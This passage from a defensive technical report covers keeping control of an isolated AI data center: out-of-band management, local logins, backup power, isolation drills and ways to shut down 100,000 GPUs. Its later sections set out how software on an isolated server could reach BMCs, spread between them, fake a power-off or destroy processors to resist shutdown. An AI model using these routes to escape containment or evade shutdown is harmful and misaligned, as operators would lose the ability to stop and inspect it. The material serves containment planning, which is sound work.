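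Stored settings raise the same problem. The agencies advise operators to keep device configurations in a central store and send them out from there, rather than trust a device's own copy, which makes tampering easier to spot. But if the central store is at headquarters, a switch replaced during the isolation can't get its settings. A read-only copy on the site's management network would supply those settings and still help operators spot tampering.

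### Logging in

Both of the operator's logins, at the management gateway and at the BMC, have to work without the company's normal login service.

For everyday management, CISA and its partners recommend a central login server that requires more than a password and has no link to the company's main store of employee accounts. This is meant to stop an intruder who steals an office worker's account from using it to manage routers. It also means the management login doesn't depend on the office login, so this is one of the few places where the security advice fully matches what an isolated site needs.

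The agencies do not tell operators where to put the login server. An isolated site needs a copy on its own management network, because a server at the far end of the management link is unreachable once that link is cut. Large companies often duplicate their login servers across several cities, which protects them from an outage in one city but does not help a site that is cut off from all of them.

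The second factor has to work on site too. A code sent to a phone needs an outside phone network, and an approval request in an app usually needs the internet. A hardware key that the local server can verify by itself needs neither, and the agencies already recommend hardware keys because they resist phishing.

A separate login service requires a second set of accounts. When an employee leaves, somebody has to remove their account from both the office system and the management system. If the site is isolated at the time, the removal from the management system has to be sent over the management link or wait until the isolation ends. Keeping a copy of the login database at the site also gives any intruder there a chance to steal it.

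### Emergency accounts

If the local login service fails as well, operators need emergency accounts stored on the gateway, switches and BMCs. CISA and its partners would allow such accounts only in emergencies. They want staff to change the password after each use and check that someone had authorised that use.

Emergency accounts are easy to manage on a handful of routers but laborious on thousands of BMCs. If every BMC has its own password, the operator needs a list of several thousand passwords, which companies usually keep in a password manager. The password manager may run on the production network or rely on the ordinary login service, and the emergency accounts would then depend on the systems they were meant to replace. An encrypted copy of the list on the management network or a printed one in a safe solves this, as long as someone updates it whenever the passwords change. Using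 a single password for all the BMCs avoids the list, but then one leak exposes every server.

A sensible compromise would be to put the strictest check at the gateway, with a hardware key, and to limit the emergency accounts on the BMCs to reading the console and switching the host off. Very few people would need accounts that can replace firmware.

### Power for the management equipment

Backup power matters even though a network cut leaves the electricity on. An operator who has isolated a site may then switch off racks at the circuit breaker. If the management switches share circuits with the servers, the operator loses those switches too, including any that serve other racks. An isolation that lasts days also leaves more time for an ordinary mains failure.

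The remedy is to put the management switches, gateway, login server and modems on their own circuits, backed by batteries and a generator. In its 2024 guidance, Ofcom expects core telecoms sites to run for at least five days without mains power, on generators that staff can refuel while they are running. Britain's electricity system operator must be able to restore all demand within the same five days after a blackout. Ofcom updated the guidance in June 2026 and, according to Comms Council UK (2026), considers about four hours of backup good practice for equipment in fixed-line access cabinets. The five-day standard is the appropriate one for an AI site's management gateway.

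Keeping this equipment running for five days is practical because it uses so little power. If each of the 105 switches in the earlier example draws 50 watts, together they need about 5 kilowatts, far less than the servers they manage. BMCs are harder to keep running, since each takes its standby power from its own server's supply and goes down with the rack. That may be acceptable, because a host without power can't do anything either. The operator should still decide in advance whether each host stays off or restarts when the power returns.

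### What Rogers rebuilt

Rogers has made many of these changes since 2022. Its new management network has its own core, distribution and access layers. At some locations it also added out-of-band links from other providers, which run all the way to the console equipment. A link that reached only the building would still have depended on Rogers' own network for the last part of the path.

Rogers also bought internet connections from other providers for its operations centre and other sites, and gave everyone on its incident and crisis teams SIM cards from rival companies. When Xona wrote its report, Rogers was still evaluating satellite links for strategic locations. Xona judged the measures satisfactory overall but wanted satellite or similar links added to the management network.

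According to the CRTC's *General Information*, the public file on the outage, Rogers confirmed to the regulator in July 2025 that it had done everything Xona recommended, and wrote on 10 July 2026 that the measures were still working. Rogers' own statements are good evidence that it built the links, but weaker evidence that its engineers could get in during another failure of the core.

The cost of a separate management network is hard to estimate. Rogers put the cost of splitting its wireless and wireline cores at 261 million Canadian dollars, but that is a different project, meant to stop one fault from taking down every service. The published version of Xona's report has no separate figure for the management network, though one may have been redacted. An AI company would also be connecting a few large buildings rather than a whole country.

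Canada has not yet decided whether to require such networks. CRTC (2025) asked for comments on recommendations from Xona and the industry committee, including one that carriers should be able to reach all core equipment over a separate physical out-of-band network or link. The committee had qualified this with "where appropriate". The regulator asked which measures should be mandatory and which should remain best practice, and it was still gathering answers in 2026.

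### How much does a second path help?

The usual argument for a second path, that two paths seldom fail at once, works well for accidents but poorly for a deliberate cut. The arithmetic below shows why, using illustrative inputs rather than measurements.

Suppose that the production path and the management path each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both paths are down together for

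0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time,

which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each path's failures have a cause that takes down both, such as a digger cutting a shared duct. The shared cause accounts for 0.1% of the time, and the remaining failures, 0.9% on each path, still overlap occasionally by chance:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11% of the time.

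That is more than nine hours a year. A modest amount of sharing makes a double failure about eleven times as likely, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

In a deliberate cut, the operator has already taken the production path down, so the 0.11% chance of both paths being down no longer applies. That figure was small mostly because production rarely fails. The relevant figure is the chance that the management path is down given that production is down, which in the example is 0.0011 divided by 0.01, or about 11%.

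Even the 11% figure doesn't quite apply, because it describes accidents, and a planned cut doesn't involve a digger severing cables. But a management path with a hidden dependency on the production network will fail in every planned cut, even if it has worked perfectly for ten years, so past reliability is weak evidence that a path will survive one.

It is more useful to count the possible hidden dependencies. Suppose that there are five (the link, the name service, the login service, the password store and the management tools) and that each has a 5% chance of secretly needing production. If these chances are independent, access survives only when all five are clean:

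0.95^5 ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

An operator who is 95% confident in each of the five parts should expect to be locked out nearly one time in four. Adding a second management link, with its own independent 5% chance of a hidden dependency, raises the chance of getting in only from 77% to 81%, because the other four parts are unchanged. Reducing the chance of a hidden dependency to 1% in all five parts raises it to 95%. On these numbers, an operator with one decent link would do better to check the login and name services than to buy another link.

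The 77% estimate is probably too low because it assumes that hidden dependencies occur independently. If the same mistake, such as a forgotten reliance on the company's DNS, causes several of them, they will tend to be all present or all absent, and the chance that access survives rises towards 95%. Shared causes improve the odds for a chain in which every part has to work, although they worsen them for two paths that back each other up. The estimate could also be too high, because companies that have never tested their management path may have far more than a 5% chance of a hidden dependency in each part.

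### Disconnecting the site to find out

Hidden dependencies are hard to find because they cause no trouble while production is running. An engineer testing the backup modem can dial in, reach the gateway and open a console even if the gateway looked up a name on the company's production DNS server and checked the password at headquarters. Diagrams don't help much either, since they show only the connections that somebody knew about.

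Recording the gateway's traffic is worth doing because it reveals some of these connections without interrupting anything. But it misses connections made only during a restart or certificate renewal. To find those, the operator has to actually disconnect the site and try to run it.

Rogers' experience shows that a gentler exercise may find little. The company held drills before its 2022 outage, but according to Xona they failed to reveal that the operations centre had no backup connection and that staff would have no way to talk to each other. After the outage, Rogers held several tabletop drills, in which people talk through an imagined emergency and rehearse their roles. Xona advised it to go beyond these where possible and to include broad failures of routing and DNS. A tabletop drill can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but it can reveal that a gateway needs a server in another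 city only if a participant already suspects it.

Facebook's drills, which it calls "storms", come much closer because they disconnect real equipment. They helped the company restart its services in 2021, but none had cut the whole backbone, so they had not tested operator access without it. Facebook said afterwards that it would look for ways to simulate such a failure. A drill tests only the loss of the links it cuts, so an operator who plans to cut every production link needs a drill that cuts them all.

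The drill also has to last long enough for cached DNS records, login sessions and IP address leases to expire. While the site is disconnected, staff should log in again rather than rely on open sessions, restart a BMC and a management switch, and use an emergency account and then change its password. Someone outside the building should try all of this through the management link, and then someone inside should try it with that link also unplugged.

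In the illustrative example, suppose that a drill would expose nine out of ten hidden dependencies and that it finds none. The chance that any one part still has a hidden dependency falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and the chance that access survives a real cut rises from 77% to about 97%. No amount of extra cable in the example raises that chance as much. The operator has to repeat the drill, however, because the result goes out of date as people change the network.

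The main drawback of a drill is lost computing time, which could be very large at a site full of AI processors. A first drill is least disruptive before the site opens, when there are no workloads to interrupt. Later, the operator can combine drills with planned maintenance or isolate one hall at a time, although isolating a single hall will miss any dependency on a server in the next one. Canada's regulator has asked carriers how often they run incident exercises, which scenarios they practise and whether exercises should be compulsory. Their answers were due in July 2026 and may better show what companies are willing to do.

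Many routers can automatically undo a configuration change if the engineer who made it loses access and doesn't confirm it within a set time. Xona noted that Rogers had not set this up on the routers involved in its outage. This timer is useful in a drill because it reconnects a site that has accidentally locked everyone out. In a real isolation, it could reconnect an intruder or a misbehaving AI system to the outside world when the operators have lost access and can't stop it. Unplugging the cable avoids this risk, but if the operator isolates the site by changing router settings, staff have to confirm the change and check that no timer is still running.

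## Can staff on site run or stop the servers with every outside link cut?

In full isolation, only people inside the building can operate the servers, and what they need depends on the task. Stopping a server requires the least, since an electrician can open a circuit breaker without logging in. Inspecting a server requires a working login and someone who understands what the screen shows. Keeping the site's services running requires almost everything the site normally fetches from elsewhere, and the list grows as the isolation continues.

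### What has to be in the building

The entries below follow from how such equipment usually works, and a particular site may differ.

| Needed on site | To keep services running | To inspect a server | To shut a server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service or emergency accounts | Yes, for staff and for programs that check each other's identity | Yes | Yes through the BMC; no at a breaker |
| Name service | Yes, constantly | Helpful; a list of addresses will do | Helpful for the BMC; no at a breaker |
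| Correct time and valid certificates | Yes | Yes, for encrypted logins | Yes for encrypted BMC logins; no at a breaker |
| Encryption keys | Yes, whenever a server restarts | Yes, to read its disks | No |
| Software images | Yes, to rebuild failed servers | Only for special diagnostic tools | No |
| Spare parts | Yes, increasingly with time | Rarely | No |
| People | Cluster engineers and repair technicians | Engineers with permission to see the data | Someone with authority to stop the work; electricians for large breakers |

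Many operators encrypt their servers' disks and store the keys on a separate key server. A server that gets its key at startup and holds it in memory runs normally after losing contact with the key server, so it's easy to forget that it needs the key server at all. But it can't read its disks after a restart. If the only key server is off site, staff can keep a healthy machine running but can't bring back one that has crashed.

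A lack of spare parts takes longer to matter. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers and each breaks down once every two years on average. About 17 will fail each day. Without repairs, the site would lose about 85 servers in five days, too few to matter much, but about 1,500, or one in eight, in three months. Deliveries can continue during a network cut, so parts are a problem mainly if the operator has also restricted what may enter the building.

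Keeping time is a smaller problem. A rooftop receiver can get the time from navigation satellites without transmitting, and a server's own clock usually drifts slowly enough to stay usable for days.

### Clouds built to run disconnected

Governments and regulated companies in Europe worry about losing access to a foreign supplier, and cloud companies have responded with products that they claim can run without the supplier. These products are the closest thing to evidence on running an isolated site. Their customers want continuity rather than containment, so the evidence is mostly about keeping services running.

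The largest example is probably the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. AWS claims in its user guide that the design lets this cloud "continue operations indefinitely" if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Before the launch, AWS promised in *Design approach* that the cloud would have separate identity, account and billing systems, a dedicated DNS service and a dedicated root certificate authority (the body whose signature makes other certificates valid). Isik (2026), AWS's chief technologist for sovereign cloud, adds in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* that authorised employees there can use a replica of the source code needed to maintain the services.

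All of this is the vendor's own account. If accurate, it covers the login, name, certificate and software rows of the table. However, "indefinitely" refers to lost communications, and even with the source code, staff would still need replacement hardware if a processor broke.

The claim was untested at the launch. heise's *Amazon's EU Cloud* reports that Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, said "We have to test this now" about running the platform with all connections to the United States cut. By then, the first customers had been using it for about six weeks.

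In an exercise on 24 October 2026, AWS switched off for several hours the two systems that normally connect its sovereign cloud to the rest of AWS, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AWS* (2026), a Greek news report of the company's announcement. One is the company's private backbone. The other is a controlled transfer system that brings in checked copies of source code and software updates and lets out a few approved kinds of routine information, according to Becker's *AWS* (2026), a German preview of the exercise. Customers' applications kept running and users could still reach their data.

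But the exercise left some outside links up. Traffic that normally used the backbone went over the public internet instead, through the sovereign cloud's own connections to European providers, and private lines to customers stayed up. This was nearly the reverse of partial isolation, in which the operator cuts the internet and keeps its private links.

The result is harder to interpret because the internet connection stayed open. If a program in Brandenburg had an unnoticed dependency on a server in the United States, its requests could have gone over the internet while the backbone was off, and the program would have kept working unless AWS also blocked those requests. Staff could presumably log in from elsewhere too, since AWS required them to be in the EU but not in the data center. A test of several hours is long enough to expose a dependency on short-lived cached records, like the one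 OpenAI had, but not a certificate that fails to renew a month later.

AWS calls the exercise the first public technical demonstration of a sovereign cloud region's independence, but the public evidence is still mostly AWS's own account. ETN's *AWS todisti*, a Finnish news report, attributes to AWS the finding that service was undisturbed. Independent auditors have also examined the cloud, but the report AWS describes is "Type 1", which covers the design and implementation of controls and does not test how they perform over months.

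A longer isolation raises two other doubts. After the launch, InfoQ (2026) reported that Sebastian Vogelsang had asked whether the software relied on licences, updates or control planes that someone outside the EU could revoke. The October exercise partly answers this, since the cloud ran without the system that delivers its updates, but a licence that expires once a year would probably have gone unnoticed. The second doubt is about expertise. AWS planned to let its European staff consult specialists elsewhere in the company to solve problems faster, but staff in a fully isolated building can't do that over the network, and they would need the help most during an unfamiliar fault.

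Google makes a stronger claim for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs on the customer's or a partner's premises. (An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside.) Its datasheet says it is designed to stay disconnected "in perpetuity" and needs neither Google's public cloud nor the internet for management. A local control plane runs the system, and Google sells the hardware and software only as a unit. Either the customer or a designated partner can operate it. In Luxembourg, according to Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google supplies the platform, LuxConnect supplies the secure data centers, and Telindus installs, maintains and updates the system.

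A product that is always disconnected has an advantage over one that disconnects for an exercise, because a hidden dependency on an outside server would make it fail at installation or soon afterwards, and the customer would complain. But the customers who could confirm that it works may not want to discuss it. An opinion article in Computer Weekly names the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO and the German armed forces as buyers. AWS claims to have held the first public exercise, but the claim covers cloud regions. Even if it is true, there could be a published test of a smaller system such as Google's.

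Microsoft's Azure Local runs on a customer's own hardware, but Microsoft's public cloud manages it. Microsoft designed the ordinary version to tolerate temporary disconnection, such as an internet provider's outage. For customers who need to stay disconnected permanently, it offers a separate option called disconnected operations, which moves the control plane onto the site as a virtual appliance, a ready-made program that runs like a separate computer. The customer has to create the appliance in Microsoft's cloud and download its files beforehand, so a site cannot adopt this option after its links are cut.

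Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, also pointed out that the customer must host the entire control plane, which significantly raises the hardware needed, and must first show Microsoft a "validated business need". Gaynor's *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (July 2026) still found the requirements burdensome and listed limited services and licensing restrictions among the drawbacks. Microsoft's documentation supports the claim that the product can run alone, but it is not a published trial of long isolation.

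These systems can run AI models. Google's datasheet lists GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, along with Google's own models, and AWS has made models with publicly released weights available in Brandenburg. These systems are weaker evidence about an AI company's largest sites, which train one model across tens of thousands of GPUs, but the same design applies. A company that wants such a site to run alone has to put the control plane, and everything the control plane depends on, inside the boundary before the links are cut.

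AWS designed its sovereign cloud to prevent operators from inspecting customers' workloads, so it is a poor guide to how inspection could work at an isolated site. Its servers use the company's Nitro system, which keeps even AWS's own operators out of those workloads, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This protects customers well, but if an AI company rented such servers and one of its models misbehaved, the cloud's local staff could stop the machines without being able to see what the model was doing. To inspect the model, the AI company would need its own people at the site, with their own logins.

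### Who is in the building, and who can get in

The organisations that run these clouds have staff with the right skills nearby, but a data center designed for remote operation may not. Its night shift might be guards, an electrician and a few technicians who replace parts in response to tickets from another city. They know the building well but may never have logged in to the cluster's control plane, and the isolation cuts them off from the people who normally give them instructions.

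Keeping more people on site is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Twenty posts take 84 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Sending a team in before a planned isolation avoids most of this cost, but in an emergency the site may have only whoever was on shift.

Staff need authority as well as skill to shut servers down. Switching off a hall full of AI servers may interrupt work worth millions, and few technicians would do that on their own judgment. The operator should therefore write down in advance who on each shift may order a shutdown and which equipment the order may cover. Otherwise staff will have to phone someone for approval. Voice calls may be acceptable under full isolation, but a mobile phone with a data connection could also link the building to the outside, and a caller claiming to be the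 head of security may be an impostor.

In the Luxembourg case, one company owns the building and another operates the platform. At a site organised this way, one firm may control the doors and breakers while the other holds the administrator accounts, so each may have to wait for the other.

Extra staff who arrive after the cut have to get through the building's security, which slowed Facebook's recovery in 2021. These controls are meant to keep out unexpected people, who often include emergency staff. Eligibility rules can further reduce the number of people who can help, and may exclude the best engineer for a particular fault. AWS limits control of its sovereign data centers, including entry, to employees living in the EU, and is gradually moving towards EU citizens only.

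If the data center was isolated because of an attack, relaxing the checks during the emergency would be a mistake, because an intruder might expect it. It is safer for the operator to vet an emergency team in advance, rehearse its entry and keep its members' names in the door system. Like the login service, that system needs a copy of its records on site. If the electronic locks fail, staff can use mechanical keys kept in a sealed safe that two people must open together. Some delay will remain, which is another reason the people already inside should be able to do the first hour's work.

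### Shutting down 100,000 GPUs

How long a shutdown takes depends mostly on how many things somebody has to touch. Consider a site with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server:

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers.

If a person needs a minute to reach each server and switch it off by its power button, switching off all 12,500 servers takes about 208 person-hours. Twenty people working without rest would finish in 10.4 hours, and a night shift of four would need 52 hours. With four servers to a rack, there are 3,125 racks. If a person can switch off a whole rack in a minute, the work falls to about 52 person-hours, or 2.6 hours for twenty people and 13 hours for four.

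Two faster methods are available, though their timings depend on further assumptions. A script on the local management network can send power-off commands to many BMCs at once. If each command takes ten seconds, including the login, and the script handles 100 servers at a time, it finishes in

12,500 × 10 ÷ 100 = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes.

The other method is to open breakers further up the electrical supply, each of which feeds many racks. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, the site's servers draw 125 megawatts in total. At 2.5 megawatts per breaker, staff would have to open 50 breakers. But data centers commonly give each rack two separate supplies so that it keeps running if one fails, and cutting both would mean opening 100.

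| Method | Assumed time for each | Total work | Time with 20 people | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power button on each of 12,500 servers | 1 minute | 208 person-hours | 10.4 hours | The BMCs |
| Power switches at each of 3,125 racks | 1 minute | 52 person-hours | 2.6 hours | Nothing in the rack |
| 100 upstream breakers | 5 minutes for a pair of electricians | 17 person-hours | 50 minutes | Nothing fed by the breakers |
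| Local BMC commands | 10 seconds, 100 at a time | One operator | 21 minutes, whatever the number of people | The BMCs |

The breaker figure is optimistic, since few sites have twenty qualified electricians on shift, and large breakers can injure or kill someone who operates them wrongly. Staff must also open breakers that sit between the backup batteries and the racks. Opening one on the grid's side of the batteries leaves the servers running, first on the batteries and then on the generators. Some halls have an emergency button that cuts power to the whole room at once. This is much quicker, but it may also stop equipment that the operator wanted to keep running, such as the management switches.

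The BMC method depends less on the number of staff, but some controllers won't respond. If 1% fail, staff will have to find and switch off 125 servers by hand. At five minutes each, that might add about ten person-hours, or half an hour for twenty people. Using the BMCs first and sending people only to the servers still running is therefore far quicker than visiting every machine.

How much the slow methods matter depends on the workload. A single training job that spans the whole site would probably stall soon after the first few hundred servers went off, because the rest need their results. Separate copies of an AI model, each running on one server, would keep running until staff shut down their servers. In the 10.4-hour case, the average copy would run for more than five hours after the decision to stop it, so staff would need to know which racks to visit first.

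### What an abrupt power cut can destroy

A BMC can request an orderly shutdown, in which the operating system closes its files and stops its programs, or it can force the server's power off. An orderly shutdown may fail if the host has frozen or an intruder controls it. A forced power-off is about as abrupt for the host as opening a breaker. Either one erases the host's memory, including any evidence there that investigators had not copied.

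After an abrupt cut, a training job usually loses only the work done since its last checkpoint, a file in which it saves its progress at intervals. If it saves every 30 minutes, it loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 25,000 GPU-hours across 100,000 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $50,000. A loss of that size should not delay an operator who believes that an AI system is attacking other computers.

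Storage servers need more care because losing power in the middle of a write can damage a database or file system. Any machine that loses power during a firmware update may not start again. It is usually better to stop the GPU servers first and leave storage running until it can shut down properly, unless storage is what the operator needs to contain. Removing 125 megawatts of demand in one step could also disturb the site's generators or the local grid, so electricians may prefer to cut power one hall at a time. Facebook took similar care when it restored its load.

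These drawbacks make the BMCs the better choice for most shutdowns, with breakers for servers that don't respond. But staff who plug a laptop into the management switch still depend on the BMCs to carry out commands. A BMC with tampered firmware could leave the host running after a power-off command and report that it is off. Staff can check that report with a handheld current meter on the rack's supply cable, because a working AI server draws kilowatts and one on standby power draws very little. If the meter shows that the host is still running, they can cut the rack's power by hand.

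## Can software on an isolated server take over the management network?

Software running on a server may be able to tamper with that server's BMC, because the two computers share a motherboard and several direct connections. To take over the management network, the software would need control of that BMC, a way to reach the other BMCs from it, and a way to get from those BMCs into their hosts. With all three, it could control machines it had no connection to when the operator isolated the site. It could also interfere with the BMCs that staff were using to stop it.

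Many servers let a host control its BMC, and nearly all let a BMC control its host, because administrators need both. Whether one BMC can reach another depends more on how the operator has built the management network, so that step is probably the easiest of the three to block.

### From the host to its BMC

Administrators use host interfaces for tasks that are awkward over a network. A new BMC may have no usable address, and someone logged in to the host can assign one. They can also reset a forgotten BMC password, read the temperature sensors or update the BMC's firmware. One script can do all this on thousands of servers.

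Many host interfaces accept commands from the host's administrator without a BMC login. This made sense when one company owned the server, ran its operating system and employed its administrator. That administrator could have opened the case anyway, and needed a way to reset a lost BMC password without knowing it. Skipping the login makes much less sense when a cloud customer, an intruder or an AI system has administrator rights.

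Moore describes several of these connections. The table covers three.

| Connection | Ordinary use | What a host administrator can do through it | What the BMC checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPMI system interface | Local management commands | Add BMC accounts, change passwords, replace firmware | No login; the command gets administrator rights unless someone has restricted the interface |
| HPE's internal channel | HPE's own management tools | Everything a BMC administrator can do through Redfish | That the request came from the host |
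| Bridges inside ASPEED's BMC chips | Low-level setup and debugging | Read and write the BMC's memory and flash storage | Nothing, unless the firmware has switched the bridges off |

Some products can restrict what the host does through the IPMI interface. OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several manufacturers build on, has a filter that limits which commands the host may send, but someone has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the owner choose what rights the host gets.

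The ASPEED bridges are the hardware flaw known as Pantsdown. The researchers Smith, Jeffery and Stanley disclosed it in January 2019 in two generations of a chip that many server makers use. Firmware can disable each bridge, but the bridges are on when the chips leave the factory, and manufacturers shipped affected products for years after the disclosure. In the second version of his talk, Moore added a third, newer generation of the chip and warned that the protective settings can be undone later. His timeline of BMC attacks does not include Pantsdown.

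Cutting the production network leaves all of these connections working, because they run inside the server. A host that uses the ASPEED bridges also sends nothing over the management network and opens no session on the BMC, so a firewall on that network would not stop it and the BMC would not record a login.

Ordinary software flaws add further routes. In 2023, the firmware security company Eclypsium described a set of flaws in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI sells to server makers. According to Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever*, an attacker could use them over the network or from a compromised host operating system.

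GPUs, network cards and power supplies also connect directly to the BMC through a bus, which the BMC uses to request information about each part. Moore found that the BMC doesn't authenticate the parts on this bus, and that some of the code that reads their responses mishandles lengths and counts. An attacker would first have to control a part's firmware, which is much harder than gaining administrator access to the host. But an AI server has more parts where an attack could start, because it has about eight GPUs and an ordinary server may have none.

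### From one BMC to another

A compromised BMC connects the host to a management network that the operator meant to keep separate. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, a notice from the security company that Moore founded, warns that BMC flaws may let attackers bypass network segmentation, which divides a network so that machines in one part cannot reach another.

How far the attacker gets depends first on whether the management switches block traffic between BMCs, as CISA and its partners advise. If the switches allow that traffic, the attacker can use one compromised BMC to try to log in to thousands of others.

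The attacker also needs a login, and may find one on a BMC. A BMC that supports IPMI 2.0 can't store passwords in the irreversible scrambled form that websites normally use, because it needs the password itself for a calculation at each login. Moore concludes that every IPMI password is stored on the controller in recoverable form, so whoever controls a BMC can learn its passwords and try them on other BMCs.

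Some organisations reuse passwords. Moore cracked passwords from corporate networks and found 1,083 records with reused passwords that organisations had chosen themselves. He also found 694 HPE controllers in 84 organisations that still had their factory passwords, and only six of these controllers were on the public internet. Nearly all 694 were iLO 4, an older model, but Moore had not searched the full range of factory passwords on the newer models.

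Giving each BMC its own password helps less than it should because of a second weakness in IPMI 2.0. When someone starts to log in, the BMC sends them a value calculated from the account's password before checking that they know the password. An attacker can then test guesses against that value on another machine without triggering a lockout or recording failed logins. According to a Dell advisory cited in The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026), this is an inherent problem with the specification and there is no patch. Moore found 61,817 internal devices that give out the value, 47% of his sample.

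A long random password still resists guessing, but a short one is especially risky in an AI data center because GPUs can guess passwords very quickly. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) estimates that eight GPUs could try every password in one large manufacturer's factory format in about an hour. Lava, the Israeli security company behind both articles, also recovered factory passwords from two current servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines. The rental company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

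An attacker may not need a password. Moore reports four chains of flaws, in three manufacturers' firmware, that let someone without a login gain administrator rights. Servers at an AI site are often identical and run the same firmware, so an attack that works on one BMC would probably work on all of them. In a mixed corporate network, the same attack might work on a few hundred machines out of several thousand.

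The operator's management software provides another route to the BMCs. It has to reach every BMC to do its job, so blocking traffic between BMCs doesn't close this route. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that installs and prepares physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could send commands of their choice to that server's BMC. The project published fixed versions in July. An AI system with a provisioning account, perhaps to set up machines for its own experiments, might reach BMCs through a flaw like this without using a host interface.

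### From a BMC to its host

An attacker with BMC administrator rights can do whatever an operator can with the same login, including restarting the host from a disk image of their choice. That is enough to take over the host without exploiting a vulnerability. On some Dell servers, the BMC also supplies small disk volumes that the host runs before its operating system loads, so a compromised BMC could supply altered ones.

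A restart interrupts a training job and drops the server out of its cluster, so staff watching the cluster would probably notice a wave of unexplained restarts. Reading or changing the memory of a running host would be less noticeable but harder. In 2019, Czarny, Gazet and Guinet used an HPE BMC to read encryption keys from the memory of a host that the NotPetya malware had locked. The researchers were demonstrating a rescue technique, but a hostile BMC could use the same access to copy anything in that part of memory.

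Moore still finds this easy on HPE's controllers when the host has loaded a particular HPE driver. He calls the same access possible but tricky on machines with ASPEED chips, and a processor feature that limits which memory a device may access can block it. Overall, he judges that chains of flaws lead to administrator rights or full control of the BMC, but that replacing the firmware is hard and running code on the live host is harder.

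Software with BMC access can also damage the hardware. In *PMFault* (2023), Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham showed that software with administrator rights on a Supermicro server could reach the chip that sets the processor's voltage through the BMC. They raised the voltage beyond its safe range and permanently destroyed the processor. They tested this in a laboratory, on particular boards. At an isolated site, software facing a shutdown could use such an attack to leave the operator with unusable servers, but it would have to destroy the hardware it was running on or reach other servers first.

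### What Moore's study counted

Moore presented his study at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2026. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, turned compiled programs back into something like source code, and looked for flaws. He then ran firmware in simulated machines, tested some of the flaws on nine physical servers from two vendors, and scanned the public internet and a sample of corporate networks to see how many devices were affected.

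This produced 123 confirmed findings, which Moore wrote up in 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. He rated nine findings critical, 14 high, and the other 100 medium, low or informational. Most of the 123 require a valid login. The findings cover more than BMCs, since the vendors with the most findings include Eaton and Lantronix, known for power equipment and console servers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* mentions only "more than a dozen" flaws, a figure from coverage around the first talk.

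The most striking result is how many devices an attacker could easily get into. Press reports gave several versions of this figure because they counted different things and divided by different totals.

| Source | What it counts | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, Black Hat | Devices open to someone with no login | 130,448 on internal networks | 8.3% before the study, 29.2% after |
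| Moore, DEF CON | The same, with default and weak passwords included | Internal sample | 12% before, 30% after |
| Network World | BMCs accessible without cracking a password | Internal networks | About 12% before, about one in three after |
| TechSpot | BMCs with at least one critical flaw | 126,761 on internal networks | Nearly 29% |
| Moore, Black Hat | Devices open to someone with no login | 125,430 on the internet, decoys included | 2.0% before, 22.9% after |
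| Moore, DEF CON | The same, with default and weak passwords included | Internet sample | 8% before, 21% after |
| TechSpot | BMCs with at least one critical flaw | More than 86,000 on the internet | 54% |

For internal networks, the figures agree fairly well. The share of devices found to be open starts at 8%, or 12% if default and weak passwords count, and rises to about 30%, which Network World rounds up to a third. The share rose because Moore applied new findings to the same machines and learned that about 27,000 of them had been open all along.

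The internet figures are less consistent. Moore's public totals include decoys, and removing the 27,796 he identified raises 22.9% to roughly 29%, close to the internal rate. TechSpot's 54% of 86,000 would be about 46,000 controllers, but Moore's slides list only 28,532 hosts at critical risk. A different denominator can't explain that gap. TechSpot quotes an email Moore wrote before the talk, so the count may have changed. His samples did change, since runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which advertised the talk, gave about 15,000 public and 125,000 internal devices.

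Moore went further, telling Network World that attackers can now fully take over the majority of IPMI devices in the world. That may be consistent with the 30% figure, because only 72,996 of the internal devices answered IPMI at all. If nearly all of the 38,119 open devices are among them, the rate is 52%.

The internal sample fits this question better because software on an isolated server would attack from inside. According to Network World, the sample came from runZero's customers. These companies pay to have their equipment scanned, and their networks hold many older HPE machines. The 30% figure is good evidence that BMCs on corporate networks are often easy to break into, but it doesn't imply that 3,750 of the 12,500 BMCs at a new AI site are open. If the site's servers are all the same model, almost none or almost all of their BMCs may be open.

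### How much of the search language models did

Moore used language models for much of the work. Between 1 July and 2 August, 206 sessions used 38 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). Half of the tokens were used to measure how common the flaws were, and 6% to develop exploits. The models wrote 161 million of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier material that they read again.

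Moore also gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware, in which he was tracking twelve flaws. All eight models found six of the flaws, but only one model found each of the two hardest. He checked every answer against the code line by line, and his scoring included a category for models that described a protective check missing from the code. Across the study, he rated severity by hand and tested on real hardware where he could. The project logged 396 failed experiments and 123 confirmed findings.

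This suggests that an AI system could find flaws of this kind, but it doesn't test whether one could do so alone, because Moore decided what was worth pursuing, supplied the hardware and threw out the wrong answers. The amount of computing required wouldn't stop an AI system at an isolated site. Writing 161 million tokens over the 33 days means writing about 56 a second, and a single AI server can usually write much faster than that, though it would also need to read the other 38 billion.

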